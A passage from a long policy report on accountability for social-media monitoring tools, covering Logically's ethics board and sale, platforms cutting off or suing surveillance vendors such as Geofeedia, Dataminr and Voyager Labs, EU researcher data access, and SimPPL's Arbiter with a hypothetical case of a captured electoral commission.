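One outside body, the International Fact-Checking Network, reviewed Logically while it was working for the unit, and renewed its certification as a fact-checker after an assessment in October 2022. The assessor, Raymond Joseph, found that Logically "easily met the criteria". The company had disclosed its British contract and its earlier pilot projects with Indian police, and Joseph quoted its client policy at length. But the network's criteria concern whether a fact-checker is independent and even-handed. They do not require anyone to examine what a government does with a monitoring report, so the certification could not show whether Logically was keeping its promise about clients.

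In April 2023 the company moved fact-checking into a separate subsidiary, Logically Facts. This helped protect the fact-checkers from commercial pressure, but it didn't add outside oversight of the monitoring business.

New Zealand handled a similar purchase more openly. Its prime minister's department commissioned Logically's *Misinformation and disinformation narratives in the 2023 New Zealand General Election*. The company put that report on its website, whereas Carlo's organisation had to uncover the British documents.

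Britain's unit became the National Security and Online Information Team in October 2023. A minister told Parliament that the new name better reflected its revised focus on the greatest national security risks from false information. The team has hired another contractor, Crisp Thinking, to help analyse social media. The government has also commissioned its own monitoring software, the Counter Disinformation Data Platform. If officials run such software themselves, no supplier's ethics board will review their searches.

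### No refusal on record

Logically took on work that went beyond misinformation, so the ethics board should have had decisions to make. Two examples, both easy to defend, are the threat monitoring for the health department and, according to Joseph, a project to identify threats to election officials and property in Colorado.

Other projects look more doubtful. Fang reports on a confidential proposal for a pilot in which Chicago police would use AI to analyse local rap music and predict violence. In 2022 Logically also worked for Canadian law enforcement on the "Freedom Convoy", a truckers' protest against Covid-19 mandates. Its team suggested that the truckers were "likely influenced by foreign adversaries". Around the same time, Logically staff commented on the protest in the Financial Times and Vice, and neither outlet told readers about the police work.

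There is no public record of the ethics board approving or refusing any of these projects, or of it refusing any other. Logically's published policies do not name a client it turned away. The board may have refused some projects quietly, since companies rarely advertise lost sales and clients often insist on confidentiality. But an outsider cannot tell a strict board from one that approved everything. Logically could have published the number of proposals it rejected each year, and the reasons, without naming the clients.

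### The Indian election offer

Logically's work with Indian police began before Jain's promise. For the 2019 state election in Maharashtra, Logically assigned 20 fact-checkers and verification specialists to work with the state's cyber police and set up a "war room" in the force's Mumbai office. Jain said the company had been monitoring candidates but found that problematic content was amplified mostly by "their followers, bots and bad actors such as foreign governments", according to Lokmat Times. Logically was therefore watching for candidates' supporters as well as foreign governments.

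On a later, undated page, Logically offers more services for Indian state elections. It would check claims, find undisclosed political advertisements and report vote-buying. It would also monitor the narratives of "bad actors and influencers", identify hate speech while "tracking perpetrators", and try to "de-anonymize bad actors".

The company had shown in August 2021 that it could identify an anonymous user, when its researchers named the Florida man behind GhostEzra, an antisemitic account popular with followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory. Many people would consider that justified, but the same methods could reveal who runs an account that mocks a chief minister. The Indian page does not define a "bad actor" or explain who would receive that person's name.

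The page displays the names of the Government of Karnataka, the Election Commission of India and an urban development project in Tumakuru, Karnataka. It does not list what any of them bought, so it is evidence only of what Logically advertised. No public evidence links the company to the monitoring system that Karnataka's cabinet approved in 2026.

Logically writes that it stays neutral in India by "engaging only with constitutional bodies". This justifies working with the Election Commission, which oversees elections independently, but is a weak reason to work with a state government, because the party that runs the state is also competing in the election. Logically's ban on political parties as clients would not stop a governing party from using the software through a ministry.

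### Insolvency and a new owner

The Gazette's *Appointment of Administrators* (2025) records that Logically's legal entity, TheLogically Ltd, entered administration (a British insolvency procedure) on 27 June 2025. The company had lost contracts with TikTok and Meta. UKTN's *AI fact checker Logically sold off in administration deal* (2025) reports that Kreatur Ltd then bought its "core technology, brand, and key assets". This was a pre-pack sale, in which the buyer and seller arrange the terms before the insolvency procedure begins.

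Ashwin Kumaraswamy, who runs Kreatur, was an early investor in Logically and one of its directors, BusinessCloud reports. The sale preserved more than 50 full-time jobs at Logically, which had employed 187 people in 2022.

The lost contracts mattered to the promise because platforms paid for fact-checking, which gave Logically a commercial reason to appear impartial. Without that business, the company depended more on the governments and businesses that bought monitoring. It had already been moving in that direction in August 2024, when it bought Insikt AI, a Barcelona company whose software maps relationships between people online and reveals "hidden links and networks" for intelligence work (Tech.eu, *Logically acquires Insikt AI to boost intelligence operations*, 2024).

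Logically now sells "narrative decision intelligence" for national security, defence, public safety and corporate risk. It still offers Logically Intelligence, along with PRISMα, a system of AI agents that answers a customer's questions, simulates what might happen next and recommends actions. In an undated interview with Net Influencer, *How Logically AI Is Turning Narrative Intelligence Into A Decision Layer*, Jain describes truth as "just one dimension" of what customers want to know and says "there's nothing that technically limits this capability to one use case."

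This change of business could make the promise meaningless without anyone breaking it. In 2021, a client that used the platform to protect its reputation would have needed the ethics board's approval, because that purpose was not countering misinformation. Logically has since described reputation and public safety as part of what it sells, so a search for critics of a police force may now count as normal use and not need the board's approval.

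Logically may also see less of what its clients do, because PRISMα can run inside a customer's own secure systems. This protects confidential data but can also keep Logically from seeing the searches. Jain says the company's software provides an "audit trail", but that would help an outside reviewer only if the customer agreed to share it.

The Ethics Charter bound TheLogically Ltd, which became insolvent. A buyer of assets does not normally inherit the seller's internal rules, but it can adopt them. Kreatur may have kept the charter, but no public document shows that it did. In its current description of itself, the company promises "clear deployment boundaries" and human review "where required", but does not mention an ethics board.

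Few people could have held the new owner to the old promise. Jain had made it to a journalist, and the people whose posts Logically reported had no contract with the company. Government clients had contracts and could have demanded limits that would bind any later owner, but those limits were meant to restrain the clients themselves.

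## Platforms as gatekeepers: Geofeedia, Dataminr and vetted researchers

Logically could promise to watch its clients, but it did not own the posts it analysed. Many were on platforms such as Facebook and X, which also hold the posts that police software and small research tools, such as SimPPL's Arbiter, need. A platform can set conditions for using its data and cut off a monitoring company that breaks them, even if the company's clients object. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter (now X) did this to Geofeedia, a police supplier, in 2016. Since then, platforms have enforced such conditions unevenly and made their data harder for researchers to get.

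### How Geofeedia lost its data

Geofeedia, a Chicago company, sold police software for searching public posts by place and topic. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California found out where the posts came from by sending public records requests to 63 law enforcement agencies in the state. *Facebook, Instagram, and Twitter Provided Data Access for a Surveillance Product* (Cagle, 2016) describes emails the agencies released. In one, a sales representative told police about Geofeedia's arrangements with Twitter and Instagram, then promoted a feature that had "covered Ferguson/Mike Brown nationally with great success". The quotation refers to the protests that followed the 2014 police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri.

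Other emails advertised sentiment analysis, alerts triggered by emoji and a feature called "user track". In June 2016 Geofeedia claimed to work with more than 500 law enforcement and public safety agencies, and a month later it was still offering "monitoring for protests". According to Cagle, police in Oakland and Baltimore used the software to monitor protests, so it had reached the "operated" level.

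Geofeedia had a different arrangement with each platform. Instagram supplied a stream of public posts, including any location attached to them. Facebook gave it the Topic Feed, a ranked list of public posts on a chosen subject, event or place, which Facebook intended for media companies and brands. Twitter let it search a database of public tweets through a subsidiary. Without these agreements, Geofeedia would have had to scrape the posts, which the platforms' terms prohibited.

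The ACLU took its findings to the platforms before publishing them. Facebook and Instagram ended Geofeedia's access on 19 September 2016. Twitter had added contract terms against surveillance in February. It sent a cease-and-desist letter when it learned of the July sales email but kept the agreement in place. It suspended Geofeedia's access on 11 October, the day the ACLU made the records public.

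Geofeedia lost three feeds that its sales staff had used to win police customers. An agency with a licence would still have had the software but received no new posts from those feeds. Cutting off the feeds required neither the agencies' agreement nor a court order.

The platforms had not found the problem themselves, however. Nicole Ozer of the ACLU, quoted in Engadget's *ACLU* (2016), said her organisation "shouldn't have to tell" Facebook and Twitter what their own developers were doing. *Firm linked to social media surveillance loses data access* (2016) reports that Facebook told reporters Geofeedia had broken its API terms. But neither Facebook nor Instagram had a public rule that specifically banned developers from using the data for surveillance. Twitter had such a rule, but Geofeedia had continued to sell protest monitoring.

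The ACLU and two racial justice groups asked the platforms to refuse data to developers whose police clients could use it for surveillance, to publish clear rules, and to audit both the developers and the people using their products. The audits are the hardest request to meet, because a platform deals with the vendor and may never see what a police officer types into the vendor's software.

### Dataminr and the meaning of surveillance

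Dataminr, another American company, began by helping hedge funds trade on breaking news and later sold alerts to newsrooms, the military and police. It had closer ties to Twitter than Geofeedia did. Twitter once owned 5% of Dataminr and gave it the "firehose", the full stream of public tweets. Dataminr could search those tweets on its own computers, so Twitter would have had less to audit than if Dataminr had searched Twitter's database and left a record of its queries there.

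Twitter imposed some limits on Dataminr. Gizmodo reports that in 2016 Twitter had Dataminr's contracts with US intelligence agencies terminated. Dataminr also stopped selling "surveillance" products to fusion centres, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. But the centres could still receive "news alerts", and Dataminr kept selling local police a product called First Alerts.

The Intercept (2020) reported that Dataminr sent tweets about demonstrations to police during the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Twitter's terms at the time barred developers from "tracking, alerting, or monitoring sensitive events" and gave protests, rallies and community organising meetings as examples (quoted in The Intercept, 2020). Company insiders later told The Intercept (2020) that human analysts did much of the work by running endless keyword searches, and they described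 the results as racial profiling.

Both companies denied that this was surveillance. Dataminr said it delivered news of emergencies such as fires, explosions and shootings. The ACLU of Northern California's *Letter to Twitter re Dataminr and surveillance* argues that the company made police surveillance easier by compiling the tweets of people discussing protests.

Dataminr has a reasonable case for some alerts, such as telling police that a crowd is blocking a main road. Nobody would call it surveillance if a local newspaper got the same message. The case is much weaker for a planned peaceful rally, where the only news is that people intend to express a political view. An alert that cites a tweet can also lead police to its author. The word "news" describes how quickly the alerts arrive, but whether they are political surveillance depends on why the police want them and which posts Dataminr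 selects.

The rule had some effect. In a December 2020 email published by the Brennan Center (2024), a police intelligence officer in Washington told Dataminr he understood that it "cannot alert on planning or scheduling" of demonstrations protected by the First Amendment. He was more worried about people bringing guns to the city on 6 January 2021, the day a crowd would attack the Capitol. He evidently thought that a ban on protest alerts still allowed warnings about armed violence, which is a sensible distinction.

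Dataminr does not seem to have kept to it. In 2022, after the Supreme Court's draft abortion decision leaked, the company sent the US Marshals Service the times and places of upcoming abortion-rights protests, according to Privacy International's *Dataminr alerts US Marshals to pro-choice protests*. The Intercept (2023), which obtained the records, found that the alerts began almost as soon as people started posting.

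Dataminr sent Los Angeles police alerts about protests over Gaza. The Intercept (2025) reports that the first, on 9 October 2023, concerned a protest blocking traffic in Beverly Hills and cited a tweet. Dataminr was therefore still using Twitter posts three years after the reports about the Floyd protests. The alert fits the company's description of its work better than those it sent to the Marshals. Jennifer Granick, an ACLU lawyer, objected that police were paying companies to watch protected political activity while the government was arresting and deporting Gaza protesters.

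These records show that police received Dataminr's alerts, which places the company at the level of "operated", but they do not connect any alert to a protester's arrest. Twitter treated Dataminr very differently from Geofeedia, although both supplied police with information about protests. Geofeedia had advertised protest monitoring in writing, while Dataminr sold news and had been Twitter's business partner.

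### Suing a company that never asked

A platform can sue a company that takes posts without an agreement. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued Voyager Labs in January 2023. Voyager is a British firm whose software helps police and companies gather information about suspects. MediaPost's *Analytics Company Voyager Labs Settles Scraping Battle With Meta* reports that Meta accused the firm of creating 38,000 fake accounts and using them to scrape data from more than 600,000 people. The complaint named the Los Angeles police as a client, according to Law360's *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Voyager Labs Ltd*.

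A judge let Meta's case against Voyager go ahead in May 2024, and the companies settled that December. Voyager agreed to stop scraping Facebook and Instagram, permanently delete the data it had collected from Meta, and pay Meta a sum. Meta announced the settlement in an update to *Leading the Fight Against Scraping-for-Hire* (Romero, 2023) but did not disclose the amount. Because Voyager settled, no court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

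The order to delete data is a stronger remedy than Geofeedia's loss of access, which didn't affect the posts the company already had. But it took 23 months. The order covers the data Voyager held, and any report that a police force had already downloaded would be much harder to recover.

Meta did worse against Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells tools for collecting web data. In January 2024 a federal judge found that Bright Data had not breached Meta's terms by scraping Facebook and Instagram, and Meta dropped the case a month later (Dubois, *Meta Drops the Case Against Bright Data*). Bright Data said it took only posts that anyone could see without an account (MediaPost, *Meta Abandons Lawsuit Against Bright Data Over Scraping*). This probably explains the different outcomes, since opening an account means accepting the platform's terms, which someone reading a public page may not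 have done.

*Facebook Drops Anti-Scraping Lawsuit Against Bright Data* (2024), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, offers a hunch about another reason Meta gave up. Companies that train AI models also want to collect large amounts of other people's data, so a win against Bright Data could later be used against Meta. If the hunch is right, platforms will be more willing to sue a company that uses fake accounts than to defend a general rule against scraping.

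### Higher prices and a closed tool

While these cases were going on, the platforms were also restricting others' access to data, through steps that were not aimed at police suppliers. Twitter withdrew its free API for academic researchers in 2023, and the following year Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts on its platforms (Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

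X later sold data through its "Pro" tier for $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year. That would be a minor expense for a supplier with government contracts as large as Zignal's, but many research groups and small newsrooms could not pay it. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, point out that commercial monitoring firms sell corporations the same data that researchers cannot get. They add that X can hardly call data too sensitive for approved researchers when it sells that data to anyone who pays.

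### Europe's vetted researchers

The European Union has tried to give researchers access to platform data by law. Its Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms whose monthly users equal at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people. They include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, and the European Commission added Reddit in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. Article 40 requires these platforms to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights.

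There are two routes:

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| In use since | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |
| Examples | Public posts and their view counts | Reported content, internal moderation guidelines |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the platform's home country, usually Ireland |
| Results so far | X rejected about three quarters of applications; TikTok approved about three quarters (researchers' own reports, March 2026) | 77 applications by 1 July 2026; none approved by mid-September |

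The vetting applies to the second route. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them (European Office of Cyprus, *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). They must state which risk they will study, and justify each kind of data they request and the period it covers. They also need a data management plan, an assessment of the privacy risks, and security that meets international standards. They must make their results available to the public free of charge (European Commission, *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*).

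If the regulator is satisfied, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform can ask for changes, and a mediator may step in. The law firm Matheson notes that the Irish regulator keeps monitoring the researchers afterwards and can withdraw access at any time if they no longer meet the conditions. Under this process, an authority outside both the platform and the research team enforces access control, purpose limitation and auditing.

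So far, the vetting process has mainly kept people out. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report that they and a colleague applied for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened. They wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator told them they had failed five of the seven criteria.

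One failure was that all three had sent proof of their positions at Dutch universities in a language that the Irish authority does not officially use. They also failed on more substantial points, because they had not shown enough about security, commercial independence, the need for the data, or what they would publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi had relied on standards that had won them research grants. They concluded that an application is a legal procedure that a university's lawyers and security staff have to prepare for, and they still defend strict safeguards for data this sensitive.

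Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), and 77 by July, according to *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report* (2026) from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reports from a conference on 16 September that none had yet succeeded, so the system had run for almost eleven months without giving any researcher data. Some of the applications were only weeks old by then, and regulators often ask for several rounds of corrections, so the figure is better evidence of delay than of refusal.

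### Public data and the case against X

The route for public data has moved faster because it skips the regulator's vetting, but it lets platforms judge applications to study their own failings. The approval rates for X and TikTok come from a tracker run by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, which relies on voluntary reports from researchers. Bruns (2026), in *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms*, adds that some platforms reject applications for reasons the Act does not allow.

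In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. It found that X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, limited how much data researchers could collect and banned them from scraping. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to fix these problems. *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists free access, faster decisions and new terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an outside audit. The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, partly because of weaknesses in the audit.

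Approved researchers may then find that much of the data is missing. Bekavac and Palmieri compared what Instagram and TikTok showed users during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections with what the platforms' research tools returned. Instagram's tool leaves out accounts with few followers, which alone excluded 49% of the posts users had seen. Within weeks, 18% to 23% of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, and political posts disappeared at about twice that rate. Collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts could use up Meta's limit of 1,000 queries a week.

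Follower limits protect ordinary people, because a researcher can't build a file on someone whose posts the tool leaves out. But the tool would also leave out the first posts of a rumour that starts with a small account, so a researcher studying the fuel-shortage claim might not see it until a popular account repeated it.

Bekavac and Palmieri could measure these gaps only because they ran fake accounts and recorded what the platforms showed those accounts. Voyager had allegedly used fake accounts too, but on a far larger scale and to gather information about the people behind the posts. It will be hard for software that detects fake accounts to distinguish an audit from surveillance. X has promised only that its contracts will not forbid researchers to scrape, so its new terms will not help much if it keeps blocking their programs by technical means.

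### Whom the gates keep out

European vetting would exclude most of the companies described so far. Geofeedia and Zignal would fail the test of independence from commercial interests, a police force is not a research organisation, and neither police nor their suppliers would want to publish what they found. An institute like GoLaxy's parent would be harder to exclude, because it belongs to a national academy of sciences and applicants do not have to be based in the EU. Its stake in GoLaxy ought to count against it, but the regulator would have to know about it.

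The same conditions exclude people who could expose surveillance. A freelance journalist has no research organisation to vouch for them, and a small civic group may not have a security department. A university researcher in Bangkok could apply, but only to study risks in the EU, so a project on how Thai officials monitor critics would probably not qualify. In Britain, which is outside the EU, a taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Legal access depends on a regulator with the power to fine a platform, and countries with weak rule of law seldom have an independent one.

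Governments can also get platform data by scraping it or hiring a company that does, and a lawsuit like Meta's is little use against a foreign security service. Technical barriers may still slow them down, as Facebook's seem to have slowed GoLaxy. But these barriers work best against outsiders, because a government can order a platform that operates in its country to cooperate, as Vietnam does with the search and identity rules in Decree 147. Vietnamese police do not need an agreement like Geofeedia's, and a platform that refuses them risks its business in the country.

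## A research group's tool: SimPPL's Arbiter and its open-source counterparts

Arbiter is a social listening tool from SimPPL, a nonprofit research lab registered in the United States. Like Geofeedia and Dataminr, SimPPL depends on platforms for much of its data, but it built Arbiter for journalists and civic groups rather than the police. SimPPL's co-founder Swapneel Mehta also lists a national regulator among the users on his personal website, *Mehtaverse*. A public body may therefore one day start using Arbiter to look for critics, the kind of problem that Logically's ethics board was supposed to handle.

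### How Arbiter works

Mehta began building systems to collect posts during a doctorate at New York University. According to Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Arbiter with Wikipedia data, SimPPL started this work because it expected platforms such as X and Reddit to restrict their APIs. Mehta explains in *Journalism + AI* that the early technology relied partly on how people share content, regardless of topic. It could therefore work in new countries and languages without anyone supplying local context.

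A journalist asks Arbiter a question. Language models and AI agents (programs that choose and carry out a series of steps) then find key terms, gather posts, group similar ones, extract the claims and follow them across platforms. *Two Years Ago, Meta Killed CrowdTangle*, an article republished by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, lists eight platforms: Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, TikTok, Reddit, Bluesky and 4chan. Wikimedia Enterprise counts nine, and the ninth may be Telegram, which appears in a sample report on SimPPL's home page.

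The posts come from platform APIs, academic datasets and companies that scrape data. SimPPL's home page mentions only "platform-approved data", which may not describe everything the scraping companies supply. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Can Arbiter replace CrowdTangle for newsrooms?*, reports that SimPPL went through months of review to get API access and still faces limits on how much it can collect. SimPPL's lawyers are reviewing the other methods for legal risks. Mehta argues that "collecting public conversations in the public interest should not be illegal", but a platform could still cut off part of Arbiter's data, as three platforms did to Geofeedia.

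Arbiter also checks claims. For each group of similar claims, it picks keywords, searches a stored copy of English Wikipedia and fetches the latest version of any matching article to compare with the claim. This should work reasonably well for a claim about a vaccine, but it is less likely to help with "fuel will run out by Friday", because an encyclopedia seldom contains current figures for fuel stocks. English Wikipedia may also have little on local disputes in some of the eight countries where SimPPL works.

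SimPPL began bringing news organisations onto the platform at the start of 2026, including the German public broadcaster Deutsche Welle, the Argentine fact-checker Chequeado and the Philippine news site Rappler. People from more than 100 organisations have registered, but they may not all use it regularly, and SimPPL's home page lists only "75+" journalists on the platform.

### Early results in Mongolia and Bangladesh

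Duuya Baatar, co-founder of the Mongolian media group Nest Center, tested Arbiter by asking about a ruling in which Mongolia's Supreme Court struck down a law against spreading "false information". Arbiter found posts from several small Facebook accounts suggesting that lawmakers could replace the law with provisions on libel and defamation. Baatar dismissed the idea, but a few weeks later parliament announced a working group on those issues. She told Nieman Lab, which first published the GIJN article, that this increased her confidence in the tool.

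This is one success, and nobody has published how many leads failed. Still, it illustrates what Mehta wants Arbiter to do. He says ordinary social listening shows where conversations are happening "as they blow up", while journalists want to be "ahead of the alert".

This kind of search is risky because the small accounts that made the result useful to Baatar may belong to private individuals who never expected a national audience. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a US research centre, proposes a narrower standard for access to platform data. Its Better Access framework covers widely spread posts, promoted content, and the accounts of governments, politicians, businesses and notable public figures. A tool limited to these categories would protect most ordinary users, but it would probably have missed Baatar's lead.

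SimPPL's best-known investigation was about Bangladesh. SimPPL's home page describes it as a national news feature in early 2024 that led to action by Meta. That May, Meta reported removing 50 Facebook accounts and 98 pages for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, according to Global Voices' *Bangladesh* (2024). The Daily Star's *Meta removes 50 FB accounts, 98 pages linked to AL, CRI* adds that about 3.4 million accounts followed at least one of the pages. Meta linked the network to people associated with the Awami League, then the ruling party, and with a nonprofit called CRI. The pages posted news about the elections and allegations against the main opposition party, the BNP.

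SimPPL's share of the credit is uncertain. *Swapneel Mehta*, a profile from Deutsche Welle's training arm, DW Akademie, says the group's work with reporters has informed enforcement by Meta and X. Meta attributes the Bangladesh takedown to its internal investigation. News coverage may have prompted Meta to investigate, but the order of events does not prove it.

Whoever deserves the credit, the target was a covert campaign supporting a ruling party, and that party could have used the same kind of search on BNP supporters.

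### What SimPPL discloses about access

The table shows who can use Arbiter and for what purposes, according to SimPPL's home page and public code and to descriptions by Mehta and Wikimedia Enterprise.

| Question | Public information |
|---|---|
| How does SimPPL vet users? | A public link invites people to register; the home page describes no vetting |
| Which uses does it forbid? | The home page lists none |
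| What does it log, and who reviews the logs? | The home page does not say |
| Can users examine individual accounts? | Yes, as part of a narrative; searching by account name is not described |
| Is it open source? | Some SimPPL code is public; Arbiter runs as a website |
| Do state bodies use it? | Yes, according to Mehta: an unnamed national regulator |

SimPPL may require users to accept detailed terms when they register, and it may screen them before giving them full access. The home page does not mention these points, but that is not evidence that SimPPL lacks rules or that anyone has misused the tool. Logically published far more about its ethics board and still left no public record of a refusal. But published rules help outsiders hold a tool's maker accountable. If a newspaper found that a ministry had used Arbiter to list protesters, readers of the home page could not tell whether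 the ministry had broken SimPPL's rules.

The sample report on Arbiter's home page analyzes accounts as well as claims. It describes a "civic narrative" spread by a cluster of 14 accounts and ranks three "top microinfluencers" by name, with scores of 0.84, 0.71 and 0.68. One of the three has 2.4 million YouTube subscribers, although "microinfluencer" usually means someone with a small following. The accounts may be invented for the demonstration. The page does not explain the scores, so an official who saw 0.84 beside a name could mistake it for the probability that the account was fake.

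The sample also traces the claim from an inauthentic account's post, through four reposts within nine minutes, to other platforms. Real protesters can also post within minutes of each other. Wikimedia Enterprise confirms that Arbiter identifies which accounts make which claims and can show who is driving each side of a debate. A user who asked about the protest call would probably get the names of the people who started it, even if Arbiter had no way to search by name.

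SimPPL's home page lists regulators as users, alongside journalists and civil-society researchers, and invites them to get in touch. SimPPL addressed another version to journalists, researchers and platforms, without mentioning regulators. Mehta's list also includes UN agencies and a national press agency, all unnamed. A "national regulator" could be a European authority checking whether platforms obey the law, or a body that licenses broadcasters for a ruling party. Mehta's statement is evidence that a state body has used the tool, though it rests on the maker's word alone, and it does not suggest political surveillance. Naming the regulator and its purpose would let people in that country ask questions.

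Wikimedia Enterprise calls SimPPL's applications open source, but this is easy to misread in Arbiter's case because users access Arbiter as a hosted tool through SimPPL's website. SimPPL's public repository *Social Media Analysis* contains lessons on measuring sentiment in tweets. Another public repository, *wikicredcon experiment*, holds a separate web project and directs readers to a registration page for Arbiter.

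### Tools that others can run themselves

Several groups with similar aims have released their code. Mozilla Foundation's *New open source tool tracking disinformation* describes SMAT, which Emmi Bevensee helped create for researchers, journalists and activists because commercial products were too expensive and served brands. Bevensee says it examines "what's being said online, who's saying it, and why". The UN's political affairs department has worked with universities in Beirut and the West Bank on software that measures sentiment in Arabic dialects. UN DPPA's *Social Media Monitoring Tool*, its public repository, gives the purpose as conflict prevention and peace mediation.

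Phoenix, from the peacebuilding nonprofit Build Up, is another open-source listening tool, and Build Up publishes ethics guidance for this kind of work. A mediator could use such a tool to learn which grievances divide two communities before inviting both to talk, and would rarely need to know who wrote a particular post. Good guidance can lead a careful team to leave names out, but a security service can download the same code and ignore the guidance, probably without Build Up ever knowing. Build Up has more influence over projects that involve its own staff, because they can refuse to help.

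The UN Development Programme (UNDP), by contrast, hands national institutions its election tools, including eMonitor+ for following online campaigning and iVerify for checking claims. The case for this is strong. A country's electoral commission has more right than a foreign charity to decide how to monitor its own election, and it should not have to depend on a company abroad that could switch off its software a week before the vote. But once an institution runs the tools, the main protection against misuse is its own independence, which it may have at the handover but lose by the next election.

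With open code, outsiders can look for errors, a small newsroom can keep using the tool after its maker closes, and journalists don't have to trust the maker with a record of what they are investigating. But the code still needs posts to analyse, and a platform could refuse access to them. SimPPL's teaching notebooks, for example, require each user to supply access keys from their own Twitter developer account. NDI's review of monitoring tools covered "closed and closing spaces", where governments restrict civic life, because a tool that suits a newsroom in one country may expose people in another.

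### A hypothetical case: the commission changes hands

The following case is hypothetical and does not describe any current user of Arbiter. An electoral commission asks for a tool to find false claims about polling places and dates. The governing and opposition parties both appoint its members, who serve fixed terms, and courts have overruled the commission twice. A research group like SimPPL approves the request.

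Eight months later the ruling party changes the law so that the president can replace the commissioners. New members arrive, but the staff, the email addresses and the official purpose stay the same. The commission then runs three searches:

1. "Which false polling dates are spreading?"
2. "Who is saying that the commission is biased?"
3. "Which accounts called for Saturday's protest outside our office?"

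The first search is what the group approved, and the third is political surveillance. The second is the hardest to judge, because an honest commission also needs to know whether people distrust it, and some of the accusations may be false. But the new commissioners can call all of the accusations election misinformation.

Such a takeover happened in Tunisia in April 2022, when President Kais Saied gave himself the power to appoint the members of the country's electoral commission. Not all takeovers are so visible. In *Governing Democracy Outside the Law*, a study of India's Election Commission, Bhat (2021) observes that such bodies need to be both independent and accountable, and that the two are hard to balance. A law that places a commission under more oversight could be a reasonable reform or the start of a takeover. The group would have to decide which while working from another country,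 probably in the middle of a campaign.

**If the group hosts the tool**, it can see all three searches, as long as it logs them. Suppose 20 of the commission's first 400 searches produced a list of accounts, and 240 of 400 do under the new members. That rise from 5% to 60% is a good reason to read the searches, but it doesn't prove misuse, because the commission may have discovered a real network of fake accounts.

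Instead of closing the commission's account, the group can turn off account lists and keep the grouping of claims. The commission would still learn about false polling dates but couldn't find out who called the protest. If the group is wrong about the takeover, this does less harm than a full ban. The group could also have given the commission this limited version from the start.

Hosting the tool does not let the group take back what the commission has already copied. If someone reviews the logs once a month, the commission could have a list of protesters for up to 30 days before anyone notices. The group would not see the commission pass the list to the police, just as Logically could not see what its clients did with their reports. After a suspension, a commission employee might sign up again through a friendly charity or the state press agency. A public registration page makes that easier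 unless someone checks each applicant.

Logs also put other users at risk. A newsroom's searches can reveal what it is investigating before it publishes. A government that learns of the logs may try to get them through a court, a hacker or an employee. The group has to keep enough data to recognise the third search without building a record of every journalist's work. It could keep full details only of searches that return accounts and delete the rest quickly.

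**If the tool runs on the commission's own servers**, the group sees only what the commission sends back. The contract could require regular copies of the logs, but the commission controls the machines and can edit the copies or stop sending them. The group can withhold updates and technical help. It could also make the software stop when a licence key expires, though a competent technician may be able to remove that check. The group could sue, but it would need the country's courts to rule against the new rulers.

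The group keeps some control if it installs only part of the system. If the dashboard runs at the commission but posts still arrive through the group's own data connection, the group can cut off new posts, as Instagram and Facebook did with Geofeedia, and old posts soon lose their value in an election. But the commission can get around this by buying posts from a scraping company. Likewise, if the group keeps the language model on its own servers, the commission can replace it with an open-weight model.

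**If the group released the code**, the commission did not need its approval, and the group may not know the commission is using the tool. If a journalist uncovers the misuse, the group can publicly condemn it but has no account to suspend. The group could have removed the function that ranks accounts before release, but that would only briefly delay an office without programmers, since ChatGPT wrote Hussain a similar program on request.

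| | Hosted | Installed on the commission's servers | Released as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the group sees | Searches and results, if it logs them | What the commission chooses to send | Nothing, unless the user reports it |
| What it can refuse | An applicant, a function or a single search | The first delivery, updates and support | Only to publish or to help |
| What it can revoke | Access, within minutes | Data or models that it still hosts | Nothing already downloaded |
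| What it can't recover | Lists already exported | The software and its results | Any copy |
| Who else could still intervene | Platforms that supply the data | The commission's own staff or courts; data suppliers | Data suppliers, if the user relies on them |

On this comparison, a group that wants to be able to stop a captured commission from using the tool should host it. The strongest argument against hosting is that it gives a few people abroad power over an election body. They could misread the politics, or give in to pressure from a donor or their own government. Publishing the conditions for suspension in advance would help, since a commission could see that a change in how members are appointed triggers a review for everyone.

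### Pressure on local staff

Suppose the group suspends the commission's access. Officials may be unable to pressure the group in Massachusetts, but a small media organisation in their own country trained the commission's staff and still has its own account. An official visits the organisation's director and mentions that its registration is due for renewal. He asks the director to persuade the group to restore the commission's access, or just to run a few searches for the commission.

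The group would see a trusted partner searching its usual topics. It might notice a sudden interest in protest organisers, but the director may be too frightened to explain it. If the tool runs on local servers, officials could instead pressure the engineer with the administrator's password.

SimPPL works with local partners, as most groups studying online speech in several countries have to. Global Voices, which runs a project tracking narratives around the world, employs local experts, but *How do narratives spread* reports that it bases some of them outside the country they study for security reasons. A group could do the same with its software by letting only people abroad restore a suspended account or read the logs. Local staff could then truthfully tell an official that they can't do either.

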